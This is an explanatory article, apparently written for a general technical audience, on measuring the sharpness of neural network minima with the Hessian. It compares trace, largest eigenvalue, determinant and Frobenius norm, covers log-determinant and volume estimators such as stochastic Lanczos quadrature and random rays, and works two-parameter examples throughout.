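# The Frobenius Norm of the Hessian as a Measure of Sharpness, and How It Is Estimated

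## What is the sharpness of a minimum, and how does the Hessian measure it?

The sharpness of a minimum is how fast a neural network's loss rises as its parameters move away from the values at which training stopped. Around a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly. Close to the minimum, the rise depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. To compare minima, researchers usually compute a single number from this matrix, such as its Frobenius norm.

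### Parameters, loss and minimum

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Let p be the number of parameters, and let θ be the list of all of them. A toy network may have a few thousand parameters, while a large language model has many billions.

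A formula assigns each training example a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct answer. The loss L(θ) is the average of these numbers over the training set. The training examples are fixed, so L depends only on θ, and one can picture it as the height of a landscape above a p-dimensional space. The gradient of L is the list of its p slopes, one per parameter. Gradient descent moves θ a small step against the gradient, computes the new gradient, and repeats. Using every example at each step takes too much computation on a large data set, so practitioners estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent.

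A minimum is a parameter setting from which no small step lowers the loss, and the gradient there is zero. In practice, people also use the word for the point where a training run stopped, even if further training could have lowered the loss a little.

With a single parameter, the second derivative of the loss measures how sharp a minimum is. Suppose the loss near the minimum is L₀ + ½hd², where L₀ is the loss at the minimum, d is the distance from it, and h is the second derivative, or curvature. If h = 1, a step of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005. If h = 100, the same step raises it by 0.5, so the second minimum is sharper.

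With many parameters, the loss can rise quickly in one direction and hardly at all in another, and flatness has no agreed definition. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) sets out three definitions then in use. The first is the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. The second is the largest rise in loss inside a small ball centred on the minimum. The third is the local curvature, which the Hessian measures.

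### The Hessian and the second-order expansion

The Hessian, H, is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is the curvature when one parameter moves alone, and each off-diagonal entry is the rate at which the slope with respect to one parameter changes as another moves. For a smooth loss, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so H is symmetric.

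The link between H and sharpness comes from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial. For a small step d away from θ, with g for the gradient at θ, the second-order version is

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Toronto, states that the error shrinks faster than the squared length of d as the step gets smaller. At a minimum, g is zero, so the middle term drops out and a small step d changes the loss by about ½ dᵀHd. The term dᵀHd is the sum of Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ over all pairs of parameters.

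A network with two parameters is enough to show the rule at work. Take a minimum where the loss is 0.2 and the Hessian is

H = [[3, 1], [1, 2]],

with the first row in the first inner bracket. If the parameters move by a and b, the loss becomes about 0.2 + ½(3a² + 2ab + 2b²). This surface is a bowl. Moving the first parameter by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.015, and moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.010. Moving both by 0.1 raises it by 0.035, which is more than the two separate rises put together. But if the first parameter goes up by 0.1 while the second goes down by 0.1, the rise is only 0.015. The off-diagonal 1 accounts for the difference: it adds 0.010 when the parameters move the same way and takes 0.010 off when they move in opposite ways.

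So the bowl is not round, and its steepest direction lies along neither parameter's axis. To find that direction, we look for vectors v that H scales without turning, so that Hv = λv. The factor λ is an eigenvalue of H, and v is its eigenvector. A symmetric p-by-p matrix has p real eigenvalues, with eigenvectors at right angles, and these eigenvectors are the principal directions of the bowl. A step of length s along one of them raises the loss by ½λs², so each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector, just as h was the curvature in the one-parameter case.

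In the example, the eigenvalues solve (3 − λ)(2 − λ) − 1 = 0, or λ² − 5λ + 5 = 0, which gives about 3.618 and 1.382. The steep direction is roughly (0.85, 0.53) and the shallow one is roughly (0.53, −0.85). Every other direction has a curvature between the two eigenvalues. A step of length 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by about 0.018 in the steep direction and 0.007 in the shallow one. The points where the loss has risen by 0.01 form an ellipse that extends about 0.074 from the minimum in the steep direction and 0.120 in the shallow one.

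Where the gradient is zero, the signs of the eigenvalues help identify the type of point. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss curves upwards in every direction and the point is a minimum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point, and the loss falls in some directions. If an eigenvalue is zero, whether the loss rises or falls along the corresponding eigenvector depends on higher-order terms that H does not contain.

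Huang and Deng's (2026) review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, reports that the Hessian of a trained network usually has a small number of large eigenvalues and a broad bulk close to zero. A few eigenvalues are often negative as well. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, point out that training probably ends at points that are not true minima, which complicates using the eigenvalues directly to measure flatness.

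### Four ways to reduce the eigenvalues to one number

The Hessian has one eigenvalue for each of the model's p parameters, so comparing the sharpness of two minima requires summarizing the eigenvalues in a single number. The four summaries below are common in the literature. They use eigenvalues ordered from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest, λₚ.

| Summary | In terms of the eigenvalues | Value for the example |
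|---|---|---|
| Trace | λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ | 5 |
| Largest eigenvalue | λ₁ | 3.618 |
| Determinant | λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₚ | 5 |
| Frobenius norm | √(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₚ²) | √15 ≈ 3.873 |

The trace is also the sum of the diagonal entries of H, here 3 + 2, so we can compute it without finding the eigenvalues.

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ₁, is the curvature in the steepest direction. If sharpness is defined as the largest rise in the loss inside a small ball of radius ε around the minimum, then to second order it equals ½λ₁ε², and the step that produces this rise runs along the top eigenvector. Dinh and colleagues' version of this measure also divides the rise by 1 + L(θ).

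The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the off-diagonal entries, here 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. (It equals the trace only by coincidence in this example.) People often work with its logarithm, the log-determinant, which turns the product of eigenvalues into a sum of their logarithms. It is useful because it determines the volume of the low-loss region around the minimum.

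The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the squared norm is 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 15. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum, 13.09 + 1.91 = 15. For any symmetric matrix H, the sum of the squared entries equals the trace of H², which is the sum of the eigenvalues of H², and these are the squares of the eigenvalues of H. Here H² = [[10, 5], [5, 5]], whose trace is 15.

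Researchers have not settled on one measure of sharpness, so two papers that both report "sharpness" may have measured different things. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, lists the trace, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm as Hessian-based measures of flatness. The spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so at a true minimum it is λ₁. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, use "sharpness" for the largest eigenvalue alone, as many authors do. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, write that researchers at first favoured the spectral norm and have since moved mostly to the trace, but they argue for a different function of the eigenvalues.

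The Hessian can also be taken with respect to the network's input, such as the pixels of an image, with the parameters held fixed. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, a 2023 paper on individual training examples, does this and then takes the trace of the squared Hessian. This gives the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix that describes how sensitive the loss is to changes in a data point. From here on, H is always the Hessian with respect to the parameters.

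### Why anyone measures sharpness

Researchers are interested in sharpness mainly because of an old conjecture that flat minima have smaller generalisation gaps than sharp ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. It can be large, because a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

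In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the argument in terms of precision in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. A sharp minimum requires exact weights, because a small rounding error spoils the fit, while at a flat minimum many of the weights can be rough. In the one-parameter case, if the loss may rise by 0.005, a weight with curvature 1 can be off by 0.1, but a weight with curvature 100 can be off by only 0.01. The second weight needs ten times the precision, or a little over three extra binary digits. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to write down, and by the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the shortest adequate description of the data, the simpler network should do better on new cases. The argument makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it, because it assumes that short descriptions and good predictions go together.

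Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea with experiments on six networks. They trained each one with small batches of 256 examples and again with large batches, a tenth of the training set at a time. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, their deeper network fitted more than 99% of the training images either way. On test images it scored about 63% after small-batch training and 58% after large-batch training. The large-batch solution was also far sharper: 422 against 13 on a scale based on the largest rise in loss the authors could find within a small box around the solution. They used that scale because computing the eigenvalues themselves was prohibitively expensive. (Their paper uses "generalization gap" for the drop in test accuracy from small batches to large ones, which is not the sense given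 above.)

Sharpness and poor test results went together in these runs, but the experiments varied batch size, so sharpness may have been a by-product rather than the cause. Zhang and colleagues note that, according to several other groups, changing the learning rate, the factor that sets the length of each training step, can compensate for the effect of batch size. Huang and Deng, writing a decade after the experiments, still call the link between flatness and generalisation a heuristic. They also warn that in many common networks one can rescale the weights to change the curvature at will without changing any output.

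A second reason, which would hold even if the conjecture failed, is that sharpness can distinguish between minima with the same low loss. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many such minima, and the loss value cannot explain why training ends at one rather than another. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives an exactly solvable model with infinitely many minima whose sharpness varies without limit, yet stochastic gradient descent with very small steps always ends at the same level of sharpness. Ordinary networks may not behave so simply, but the result shows that the training method alone can determine the sharpness of the minimum it reaches.

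Either purpose requires a number that can be computed in practice. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) compared minima that did well on new data with minima that did badly. For a network of 3,781 parameters, they computed the Hessian's eigenvalues and used the logarithm of the product of the largest ones. For a network of about half a million parameters, the full spectrum took too much computation, so they instead used a statistical estimate of the Frobenius norm, which they called "not perfect but computationally feasible".

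## Why can the determinant of a neural network's Hessian not simply be computed?

Wu and colleagues wanted to measure the volume of parameter space around a minimum in which the loss stays low. If the loss near the minimum is bowl-shaped, the determinant of the Hessian gives this volume. They could not compute the volume for a large network, so they turned to the Frobenius norm.

### The volume of the low-loss region

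Let T be the largest rise in loss that we are willing to tolerate. A step from the minimum with components s₁, …, sₚ along the eigenvectors raises the loss by about ½(λ₁s₁² + … + λₚsₚ²). The points where this sum equals T form an ellipsoid. Along eigenvector i alone, the rise reaches T when ½λᵢs² = T, so the ellipsoid has radius √(2T/λᵢ) in that direction. Its volume is the product of the p radii times ωₚ, the volume of a ball of radius one in p dimensions:

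volume ≈ ωₚ (2T)^(p/2) / √(det H).

For the two-parameter example, with determinant 5 and T = 0.01, the area is π × 0.02/√5, or about 0.028. The radii found earlier, 0.074 and 0.120, give the same area.

When we compare the volumes of two minima of one network at the same T, everything except the determinant cancels, so the difference in log-volume is minus half the difference in log-determinant. Modest differences in curvature compound over many dimensions. If every eigenvalue of a 3,781-parameter network is half as large at one minimum as at another, the flatter minimum has about 10⁵⁶⁹ times the volume. For the same reason, people compute the log-determinant instead of multiplying the eigenvalues together directly. If all 3,781 eigenvalues were 0.0001, their product would be 10⁻¹⁵¹²⁴, and double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero.

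Researchers want the volume for several reasons. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) examines the volume hypothesis, which holds that gradient descent tends to find the minima that take up the most volume. An introductory post, *Hessian and Basin volume*, connects volume to description length, because the number of bits needed to locate a low-loss region is minus the base-2 logarithm of its volume, weighted by the distribution of the network's initial parameters. *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix* (Zhang and Spall, 2026) explains that in Bayesian statistics, a standard approximation to the evidence for a model includes the term −½ log det H.

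### The size of the matrix

The usual way to compute a log-determinant is Cholesky factorisation, which writes H as RᵀR, where R has zeros below its diagonal. The log-determinant is then twice the sum of the logarithms of R's diagonal entries. The method stores p² numbers and takes about p³/3 arithmetic operations, counting both additions and multiplications. The memory figures in the table are based on four bytes per entry.

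| Parameters | Entries of H | Memory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,781 | 14.3 million | 57 megabytes | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 500,000 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 terabyte | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 7 billion | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 196 exabytes | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |

The smallest case fits on a laptop. The middle case is about the size of the network for which Wu and colleagues gave up on computing the full spectrum, and it is demanding but not unreasonable. At 10¹³ operations per second, the factorisation would take a little over an hour if the machine could hold the matrix. Filling the matrix would take longer, because each column is the product of H with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and 500,000 such products at one second each would take almost six days. H is symmetric, so only about half of it needs to be stored, but that saving is too small to make a real difference.

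The approach is infeasible for a model with 7 billion parameters, a modest size for a language model. Storing the Hessian would take almost 200 million one-terabyte drives, and factorising it would take about 3,600 years on a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second.

### Eigenvalues at zero and below

The exact determinant would be of little use even if a computer were large enough to handle the matrix. Suppose the loss is x₁² + x₂² and a third parameter, x₃, has no effect on it. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2, 2 and 0, so its determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. This is correct, since the low-loss region is an infinitely long cylinder. But one such parameter makes the volume infinite whatever the curvature in the other directions.

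Negative eigenvalues cause a different failure. The quadratic approximation decreases along their eigenvectors, so the region is unbounded in those directions. If the number of negative eigenvalues is odd, the determinant is negative and its square root is not a real number. With an even number, the determinant is positive and the formula returns a plausible value even though the region is not an ellipsoid.

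Both problems are normal in trained networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed exact spectra for networks of a few thousand parameters and found the near-zero bulk and the few large eigenvalues described earlier. When they trained a network on points from k clusters, one cluster per class, the number of large eigenvalues matched k, though it did not in some further runs with a different activation function. They also kept 1,000 images of handwritten digits fixed and widened the hidden layers from 10 units to 70. The upper end of the spectrum kept its shape, so the additional parameters mostly added eigenvalues near zero.

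Sagun and colleagues explain the zeros by splitting the Hessian in two. Let fᵢ be the network's output on training example i, and let ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that output. For N examples, the chain rule gives

H = (1/N) Σ ℓ″ᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇²fᵢ.

Each matrix ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ has curvature only in the direction of ∇fᵢ. The first sum therefore has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, so for a network with p parameters, at least p − N of its eigenvalues are zero. The second sum is small late in training if the ℓ′ᵢ are close to zero, or if they are unrelated to the ∇²fᵢ and the terms average out. It is rarely exactly zero, so it spreads the zero eigenvalues into a narrow band around zero. It is also the only possible source of negative eigenvalues, because ℓ″ᵢ is never negative for the usual losses. Sagun and colleagues still found negative eigenvalues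 after training far past the point where the loss had stopped improving noticeably, but they were orders of magnitude smaller in size than the large positive ones.

Granziol reaches a similar conclusion by counting neurons. He argues that the rank of the Hessian (the number of its non-zero eigenvalues) is at most 4 × (number of classes) × (number of neurons + number of inputs). For VGG-16, an image classifier with about 16 million parameters, trained on ten classes of small photographs, this limit is 577,600, so at least 96.4% of the eigenvalues would be exactly zero. That figure uses 1,024 inputs, one per pixel, and counting the three colour channels separately lowers it to 95.9%.

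The derivation is loose because it assumes a loss close to zero, and the three-parameter model that motivates it leaves out some second derivatives. Still, the argument from training examples gives almost the same result. The data set has 50,000 training images with ten outputs each, so the first sum has at most 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and about 97% of its spectrum is zero. Granziol also tested the limit numerically with the Lanczos algorithm, which condenses a spectrum into a few representative values. The share of the spectrum at the value nearest zero mostly met the limit. Where it fell short, another representative value was very close to that one, and he notes that the number of Lanczos steps can change the result.

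In practice, a program will report millions of tiny eigenvalues and few exact zeros. This makes the log-determinant finite, but its value then depends mostly on the least reliable eigenvalues. An error of 0.001 hardly changes the logarithm of an eigenvalue of 10, but it can double an eigenvalue of 0.001 and so add 0.69 to the log-determinant. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) puts the typical error of one product of the Hessian with a unit vector at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in a common 16-bit format. At either precision, nobody can tell an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁸. If this is true of a million eigenvalues, the log-determinant is uncertain by about 4.6 million, whereas doubling each of the ten largest eigenvalues would change it by only about 7.

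### Leaving out the small eigenvalues

Wu and colleagues ignored the small eigenvalues. Their measure, V(k) = log λ₁ + … + log λₖ, uses only the k largest eigenvalues, all of them positive, and they treat it as the logarithm of an inverse volume. They conjecture that good solutions form a connected, high-dimensional surface on which the loss is constant, and that the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues point along this surface. If so, V(k) measures how narrow the valley around the surface is, but not how far the surface extends.

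It may make more sense to measure a cross-section of the valley than its volume, because more than one minimum may lie in the same valley. Sagun and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 1,000, then continued training from the end point with batches of 32. The later solution was about one percentage point more accurate, yet there was no loss barrier on the straight line between the two. If both solutions lie in a single low-loss region, the volume of that region cannot distinguish them.

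The weakness of V(k) is that k is arbitrary. Suppose one minimum has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 1, and another has 20, 10 and 0.1. The first is sharper for k = 1 and k = 3, but the second is sharper for k = 2, where the products are 100 and 200. We also can't use a different k for each minimum. A reply in the discussion of *Hessian and Basin volume* points out that dropping a direction amounts to giving it a size of exactly 1, and what a size of 1 means depends on the scale of the parameters.

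In *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2021) object to the quadratic approximation itself, because it assumes the loss is smooth and convex around the minimum, which may be true only in a very small neighbourhood. The same objection applies to every other measure built from the Hessian at a single point.

### Adding a constant to every eigenvalue

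A less drastic fix is to keep all the directions and replace H with A = H + cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is a positive constant. This adds c to every eigenvalue, so if H has no negative eigenvalues, no radius can exceed √(2T/c).

One natural value for c is the weight decay coefficient γ. Many training runs penalise large weights by adding ½γ‖θ‖² to the loss, and this penalty has curvature γ in every direction. If we count it as part of the loss, the shift by γ is exact. With a typical γ of 0.0005 and T = 0.01, a direction with no curvature of its own has a radius of 6.3, while a direction with curvature 10 has a radius of 0.045.

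The other natural source for c is the random distribution of the initial weights. Parameter settings far outside it hardly matter, since training seldom reaches them. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ, a flat direction should count for a length of about σ, which makes c proportional to 1/σ². For σ = 0.05 and T = 0.01, a radius of exactly σ requires c = 8, which is 16,000 times the value from weight decay. For a network like VGG-16, with more than 15 million flat directions, switching between these two values changes the log-determinant by about 150 million.

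Much of this cancels when we compare two minima, but only if they have the same number of flat directions. A large c also hides differences between minima, because log(λ + c) is almost log c for any eigenvalue much smaller than c. A small c may not make the matrix positive definite, since an eigenvalue of −0.01 stays negative after we add 0.0005. *Hessian and Basin volume* recommends the shift as a simple approximation but says it is only partly justified. For instance, it is unclear whether σ should describe the weights before or after training.

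### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

We can estimate the shifted log-determinant without writing out the matrix A = H + cI. The method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, needs only products of A with vectors. A program can compute Hv from gradients, and because Av = Hv + cv, adding the shift takes almost no extra computation.

The log-determinant of A is log λ₁ + … + log λₚ, where the λᵢ are now the eigenvalues of A. This sum is the trace of log A, the matrix with the same eigenvectors as A and eigenvalues log λᵢ. If the entries of a random vector z are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then zᵀ(log A)z equals that trace on average. The steps below approximate zᵀ(log A)z without forming log A.

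1. Draw z and divide it by √p, which gives a vector q₁ of length one.
2. Compute Aq₁. Let α₁ be its component along q₁, and subtract that component. Let β₁ be the length of what remains, and rescale the remainder to length one to get q₂.
3. Compute Aq₂, let α₂ be its component along q₂, and subtract the components along q₁ and q₂. The remainder gives β₂ and q₃. Continue until there have been m products.
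4. Build an m-by-m matrix S with α₁, …, αₘ on the diagonal, β₁, …, βₘ₋₁ directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere.
5. Find the eigenvalues μⱼ of S, which is quick because S is small. Let wⱼ be the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector. The estimate for this probe is p(w₁ log μ₁ + … + wₘ log μₘ).
6. Repeat with fresh random vectors and average the results.

In the two-parameter example with c = 0, the probe (1, 1) gives S = [[3.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] after two products, and an estimate of 2.47. The probe (1, −1) gives an estimate of 0.75. The two estimates average 1.61, the logarithm of 5.

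After m steps, the method approximates all p eigenvalues with only m representative values. The result for each probe would be exact if the logarithm were a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less, so the method's accuracy depends on how closely such a polynomial can approximate the logarithm between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Polynomials approximate the logarithm poorly near zero, where it falls steeply.

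Zhang and Spall split the total error into parts from this polynomial fit, the random choice of probes and inaccurate products. Their bound on the first part shrinks with each step by a factor that depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If the largest is 50 and the shift is 0.0005, the ratio is about 100,000, and each further factor of ten in guaranteed accuracy takes roughly 180 more products per probe. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller, but it shows why *Hessian and Basin volume* warns that the method works well only when the shift is much larger than the finest detail the quadrature can resolve.

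The published successes come mostly from easier matrices. In Zhang and Spall's largest test, with 3,002 parameters, the typical error was below 1% after at most two steps with a single probe. But that matrix was diagonal with only three distinct eigenvalues, so the choice of probe made no difference. In their other two tests, the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue was below 14. *A Range-Deflated Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature Method for Large-Scale Log-Determinant Estimation* (2026) reduces the error from the probes with a correction from a more efficient trace estimator, but it too requires every eigenvalue to be positive. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026), which applies the quadrature to neural networks, excludes eigenvalues in a band around zero from its counts of flat and downward-curving directions because the estimates there are too imprecise. Those eigenvalues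 can't be excluded when computing a log-determinant, which depends on all of them.

Size is no longer the main difficulty. Granziol and Juarev ran the quadrature on language models of up to about 120 billion parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds on eight graphics processors, for a batch of 80 text sequences. They estimated the overall shape of the spectrum, not the determinant. On the largest model they could run only ten steps, so each probe reduced 120 billion eigenvalues to ten values, some of them large and negative. A shift big enough to make all ten positive would be much larger than most of the other eigenvalues.

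### Measuring the volume with random rays

One can also measure the region directly, without the Hessian. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) move away from the minimum in a random direction and record the distance r at which the loss reaches 0.1. They repeat this for 3,000 directions and estimate the volume as ωₚ times the average of rᵖ. The region does not have to be an ellipsoid, but the formula counts only the points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the region. The method still works when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, as long as the loss eventually rises.

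Each ray requires only evaluations of the loss, but Fan and colleagues use 500 directions and about 50,000 passes through the data set for a single volume.

The estimate is correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) explain why in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Along a random unit vector u with components u₁, …, uₚ along the eigenvectors, the ellipsoid's edge is at the distance r where ½r²(λ₁u₁² + … + λₚuₚ²) = T. In many dimensions each uᵢ² is about 1/p, so the sum is close to the average eigenvalue, and nearly every ray has a length close to √(2T / average eigenvalue). The square of this length is the harmonic mean of the squared radii, but the true volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger unless all the radii are equal.

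If a network has 1,000 parameters, half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.01, and 2T = 1, then the squared radii are 1 and 100. Their geometric mean is 10 and their harmonic mean is about 1.98. Estimating the volume from a typical ray therefore underestimates it by a factor of (10/1.98)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10³⁵¹.

The missing volume lies in rare directions that line up with the longest axes. With a million parameters, a ray that is 1% longer than another counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much in the average, so the longest ray in the sample determines the estimate. Taking more rays raises the estimate slowly and does not fix the problem. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the differences between their minima are large enough for the ranking to hold, and they see the same trends with only 50 directions. But consistent rankings do not establish that the quantity is volume. The length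 of a typical ray depends on the average eigenvalue, the trace divided by p, so two minima with the same trace and very different determinants would give similar estimates.

Scherlis and Belrose correct the method by aiming more rays along flat directions. They draw a uniform random vector u as before, multiply it by a matrix P with determinant 1 that stretches the flat directions, and measure the distance r along v = Pu. To compensate for the uneven sampling, they divide rᵖ by |v|ᵖ, where |v| is the length of v. The average remains correct for any such P, and a good P reduces the scatter. For a perfect ellipsoid, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2), with which a single ray gives the exact volume.

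Since nobody can compute H^(−1/2) for a large network, the two researchers use substitutes that take less computation. The most convenient comes from Adam, a variant of gradient descent that keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. On a network of 4,810 parameters, this substitute and others that treat each parameter separately gave much larger estimates than plain random rays. A version based on the full Hessian was hardly better than no correction, which surprised the researchers. They suggest this may be because the directions of least curvature at the centre do not quite align with the directions in which the region extends furthest.

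Larger estimates are better because the method almost never overestimates the volume. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an estimate exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ. An overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and even that would be trivial compared with errors of thousands or millions of orders. Each estimate can therefore be safely treated as a lower bound, and the P that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate.

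Two further changes deal with infinite volumes. Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by the probability density of the initial parameters, so a direction of unlimited length contributes a finite amount. Even small networks need this, because some pixels in their handwritten-digit dataset are never used, and the weights attached to those pixels can take any value. They also define the region by behaviour instead of loss, including a point if the network's output probabilities there stay close to those of the trained network. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This divergence is zero at the trained network and positive wherever the outputs differ, so the trained network is always a minimum, even when training stopped early.

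For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that a random draw from the initial distribution would land in this region is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The estimate grows with the permitted divergence at about the rate expected for a quadratic bowl. It is not known how close the estimate is to the true volume. One suggested check is to compare it with a reference value from a much slower method based on a noisy form of gradient descent.

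## What does the Frobenius norm measure that the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the determinant do not?

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the curvature around a minimum, whatever its sign, and gives one large eigenvalue far more weight than many small ones. It is therefore rather different from the volume that Wu and colleagues wanted to measure. We can compare the four summaries by moving all the parameters at random and working out how the loss changes.

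### A random step away from the minimum

Let v be a vector of p independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ be a small positive number. If the parameters move from the minimum by σv, the loss rises by about ½σ²vᵀHv. Write z₁, …, zₚ for the components of v along the eigenvectors. Rotating the axes does not change the distribution of v, so the zᵢ are also independent standard normal draws, and

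rise ≈ ½σ²(λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λₚzₚ²).

The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so the mean rise is ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and term i has variance 2 × (½σ²λᵢ)² = ½σ⁴λᵢ². The gradient after the step is about σHv, with component σλᵢzᵢ along eigenvector i, so its mean squared length is about σ² times the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the table, F is the Frobenius norm, and the values are for the two-parameter example, which has trace 5 and F² = 15.

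| After a random step σv | Formula | Example with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rise in loss | ½σ² × trace | 0.025 |
| Variance of the rise | ½σ⁴F² | 0.00075 |
| Mean squared length of the gradient | σ²F² | 0.15 |

The trace determines the average rise in loss after a random disturbance, while F determines how much that rise varies and how steep the loss typically is afterwards. In the example, the standard deviation of the rise is 0.027, slightly more than the mean.

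The largest eigenvalue describes the worst step of a given length. A random step v is very different from that one, because on average only 1/p of its squared length lies along the top eigenvector.

Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, fit all four summaries into one scheme. They apply a function to ½vᵀHv, average the result over a chosen set of steps v, and apply a second function to the average. Twice the variance of ½vᵀHv for standard normal v gives F² (their table of examples omits the square). For the determinant, they integrate exp(−½vᵀHv) over all of parameter space, which gives (2π)^(p/2)/√(det H) if every eigenvalue is positive. The determinant therefore depends on steps of every length, including very long ones along flat directions, whereas the trace and F can be computed from steps of ordinary size.

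All these statements are exact only for a quadratic loss or in the limit of small σ. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, also measured the average and worst-case rises in loss for larger steps, scaling the noise in each parameter to its size. They report that the size of the step typically mattered much more for explaining generalisation than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. They did not test the Frobenius norm.

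### What the variance adds to the mean

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters. At one minimum, a single eigenvalue is 10 and the rest are zero. At another, all 1,000 eigenvalues are 0.01. Both traces are 10, so a random step with σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 on average at either minimum. The Frobenius norm is 10 at the first and 0.32 at the second, and the rise in loss varies much more at the first. There, half of all steps raise the loss by less than 0.023, and one in twenty raises it by more than 0.19. At the second, the rise is almost always between 0.043 and 0.057.

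F is not purely a measure of unevenness, however. If μ is the mean of the eigenvalues and s² is their variance, then

F² = p(μ² + s²).

F can be large because the eigenvalues are large on average, spread out, or both. Even a round bowl has a positive F, since the random steps differ in length.

Dividing F by the trace removes the overall scale and leaves only the unevenness of the eigenvalues. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that this unevenness is what matters for generalisation, and that the trace and the largest eigenvalue each reflect only part of the spectrum. They divide the eigenvalues by their sum, treat the results as probabilities qᵢ, and compute the Rényi entropy, log(Σ qᵢ^α)/(1 − α), which is largest when the eigenvalues are all equal. They define sharpness as the negative of this entropy. For α = 2 it equals 2 log(F/trace), which is 0 for the first minimum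 above and −6.9 for the second. In practice they favour α = 0.5 or 1.5 and apply the measure to one layer at a time. They warn that any α above 1 amplifies the large eigenvalues and neglects smaller ones, and the same is true of F.

They also considered the plain variance s² but rejected it, arguing that eigenvalues near zero contribute a lot to it. This is doubtful for the usual spectra of trained networks. If 3% of the eigenvalues share one positive value and the rest are zero, the zeros contribute only 3% of the variance and nothing to F².

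A simple network shows where the difference between trace and norm can come from. Singh and colleagues study networks with two layers of weights and no non-linearity, trained on squared error. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance 1, and the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and the output. Near zero loss, each non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is then a squared singular value of the first weight matrix plus one of the second. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions.)

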